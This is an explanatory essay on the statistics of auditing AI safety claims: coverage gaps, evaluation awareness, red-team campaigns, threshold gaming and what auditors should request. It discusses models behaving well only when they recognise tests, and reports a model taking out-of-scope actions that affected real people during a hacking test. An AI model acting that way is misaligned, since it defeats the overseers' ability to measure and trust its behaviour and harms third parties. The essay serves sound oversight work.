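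Suppose a safe model would always produce reassuring evidence of each kind, and a misaligned one would do so a third of the time. If the four kinds of evidence are independent, together they shift the odds towards safety by a factor of $3^4$, or 81. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model has some property that makes all four reassuring at once, such as a habit of behaving well whenever people are watching. The probability of four reassuring results from a misaligned model is then

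$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{81} \approx 0.11$$

and the combined factor falls to 9. An auditor should therefore ask what single fault could make every line of evidence wrong.

METR had much greater access for two reviews it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from models available on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

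METR's greater access didn't give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows readers where they have to trust its judgement.

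More data might not have resolved METR's uncertainty, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Still, auditors could often report the number of observations and the width of an interval without revealing confidential details.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready to support it. Companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a good reason for auditors to require a precise claim before they examine the evidence for it.

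### When the test differs from real use

One objection to statistical thresholds is that bias often matters more than sampling error. Test prompts may differ from the requests a model receives after release, and adding more prompts like them will not correct the bias.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, prompts from the benchmarks scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. A second measure gave nearly the same result. Because the real queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

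A simple calculation shows how much a gap in coverage can matter. Suppose a share $w$ of real requests is of a kind that the test leaves out, and the upper limit on the harm rate for the other requests is $u$. The upper limit on the overall harm rate is then

$$(1-w)\,u + w$$

because the model might do harm on every request of the missing kind. With 10,000 clean prompts, $u$ is about 0.03%. If 5% of real requests are of the missing kind, the overall limit is still just over 5%, and another million prompts of the old kind would barely change it. But 300 clean prompts of the missing kind would bring it down to about 0.08%. (The two limits hold together with at least 90% confidence.) The objection is therefore a reason to spread a sample over more kinds of request, and each kind still needs enough prompts.

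Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, sets a different kind of limit. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that it may be more common than the company believes. Suppose there is a probability $a$ that a dangerous model recognises the whole test and behaves well throughout. If it would otherwise do harm at rate $p$, the probability of a clean result is

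$$a + (1-a)(1-p)^n$$

As $n$ grows, this falls towards $a$ but never below it. If $a$ is 5%, a clean result can shift the odds towards safety by a factor of at most 20, even after a billion prompts. The factor of 100 in the earlier example would require $a$ to be below 1%.

Kaur makes a similar point using information theory. If the model follows a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, combining several kinds of evidence can't reveal more than that strategy allows.

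The limit depends on the model recognising the test as a whole. If the model recognised a random 20% of prompts and behaved well on those, its observed harm rate would fall from 1% to 0.8%, and 25% more prompts would restore the expected number of harmful responses. Auditors should therefore ask whether a model that recognised one test prompt would be likely to recognise the rest. This is more likely when prompts share a format or tasks share an artificial environment.

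### When large samples cost too much

Some agent tasks take experts weeks to build, so demanding 915 of them would be unrealistic. But the number of trials needed depends on how well each one separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, and a skilled attack can separate them far better than a single prompt.

In Kaur's earlier illustration, one failed red-team campaign shifted the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If the campaigns are independent, two failures would give a factor of 81 and three would give 729, so it would take three to meet the required factor of 100.

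The saving depends on knowing how often the campaign succeeds against dangerous models and against acceptable ones. Developers can measure the first rate on a positive control and reuse it for later models, provided the procedure stays the same and still works on them. The second rate is harder to measure, but an auditor can use an upper limit for it, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

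A developer that can't run either a large sample or a positive control has to make a smaller claim. Kaur proposes a ladder of claims, in which any clean test supports an upper limit on the harm rate, even if that limit is high, and stronger claims about safety require progressively more trials. A developer with 20 clean agent tasks can report an upper limit of 13.9%, but would need much more evidence to say the capability is absent.

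### When one demonstration is enough

An auditor doesn't need a large sample to establish that something can happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute. These actions affected real people and organisations. One confirmed case was enough to disprove any claim that the model would always stay within the scope of a test.

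Sample size still affects the chance of seeing that first case. At the same rate of unsanctioned actions, a tester who ran the challenge only five times would have a 31% chance of seeing none.

It also matters for estimating how common the behaviour is. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate would be 11% to 35%. That interval applies to one challenge, run with internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. A claim about other challenges would need runs on more challenges, because all 43 runs used the same one.

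The amount of evidence an auditor should demand depends on whether the claim is that a behaviour occurs or that it is rare. One verified case can justify investigating a model or delaying its release, but a claim that the behaviour is rare needs a large and varied sample.

### When developers aim for the threshold

A fixed pass mark gives developers a reason to optimise for the mark itself. Mahale's results show how they could do this by making explanations vaguer. The statement that came from 41% of analyses was one of nine possible statements. When Mahale used a coarser scheme with only two, the more common one came from 73%, close to the loosest pass mark of 80%. A sufficiently vague statement would always pass. A provider could also leave out analyses that tend to disagree, so an auditor should check the list for missing methods.

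In behavioural tests, an auditor can remove the incentive to keep samples small by passing a model only when the upper confidence limit on its harm rate is below the threshold. Developers then gain from testing more. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the model's true harm rate is 0.5%. The model has a 22% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts, which allows no failures, and about a 79% chance of passing a test of 2,000 prompts, which allows 12.

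Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has taught its models only to do well on alignment benchmarks. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets private, and that developers report how much more often new kinds of attack succeed than known ones. A large gap would suggest that the model had learned to refuse familiar wording rather than to avoid the harm itself.

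These risks are a good reason to publish the counts and the interval alongside any verdict, so that a reader who prefers a different threshold can apply it.

### What to request

Kaur's reporting template for a clean red-team result has 22 entries for each type of harm. Most developers already have the basic counts needed to fill it in. The essential entries are the unit of analysis, the number of trials, the number of harmful results in the same unit, the number of answers per prompt and the correlation between related prompts. An auditor can calculate many of the other entries from these.

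The template warns against putting the effective sample size into an exact confidence interval, because that interval assumes a whole number of independent trials. Suppose an evaluation has 520 prompts in 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within families and a true harm rate of 1%. The probability of observing no harmful responses is 0.5% if the prompts are treated as independent, 6.4% using the effective sample size of 274, and 2.6% under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends, which lets the harm rate vary by family. Using the effective sample size overcorrects here, so an auditor should ask for each family's results and fit the beta-binomial model directly.

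Van der Ben and colleagues have a shorter checklist for feature labels. It covers the text collection, the number of excerpts and how the researchers chose them, the number of separate draws, the model that wrote the labels, and at least one measure of stability.

For any claim, the auditor should ask for a protocol dated before the results, a list of every test the developer ran, and a description of anything it withheld. Other requests depend on the claim.

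| Claim | What to request |
|---|---|
| The model's harm rate is below a limit | Counts of harmful results and trials in the same unit, the upper confidence limit, and a comparison of the prompts with real use |
| A new model is safer than the old one | Both models' scores on each item, the paired difference with its interval, and the minimum detectable effect |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | The procedure's success rate on a positive control, the highest success rate that the results allow, and the tools and time that testers had |
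| The model gives people no meaningful uplift | The number of people or teams in each group, one main outcome fixed in advance, and an interval that excludes any uplift large enough to matter |
| A feature represents a concept | Label scores over several draws of fresh excerpts, tests on near misses and on new examples of the concept, and the number of features searched |
| A probe detects deception | Misses and false alarms at the threshold in use, on topics and styles of text that were absent from training |
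| A circuit explains a behaviour | Faithfulness on new prompts, overlap across resampled prompts and settings, and the share of defensible analyses that lead to the same statement |
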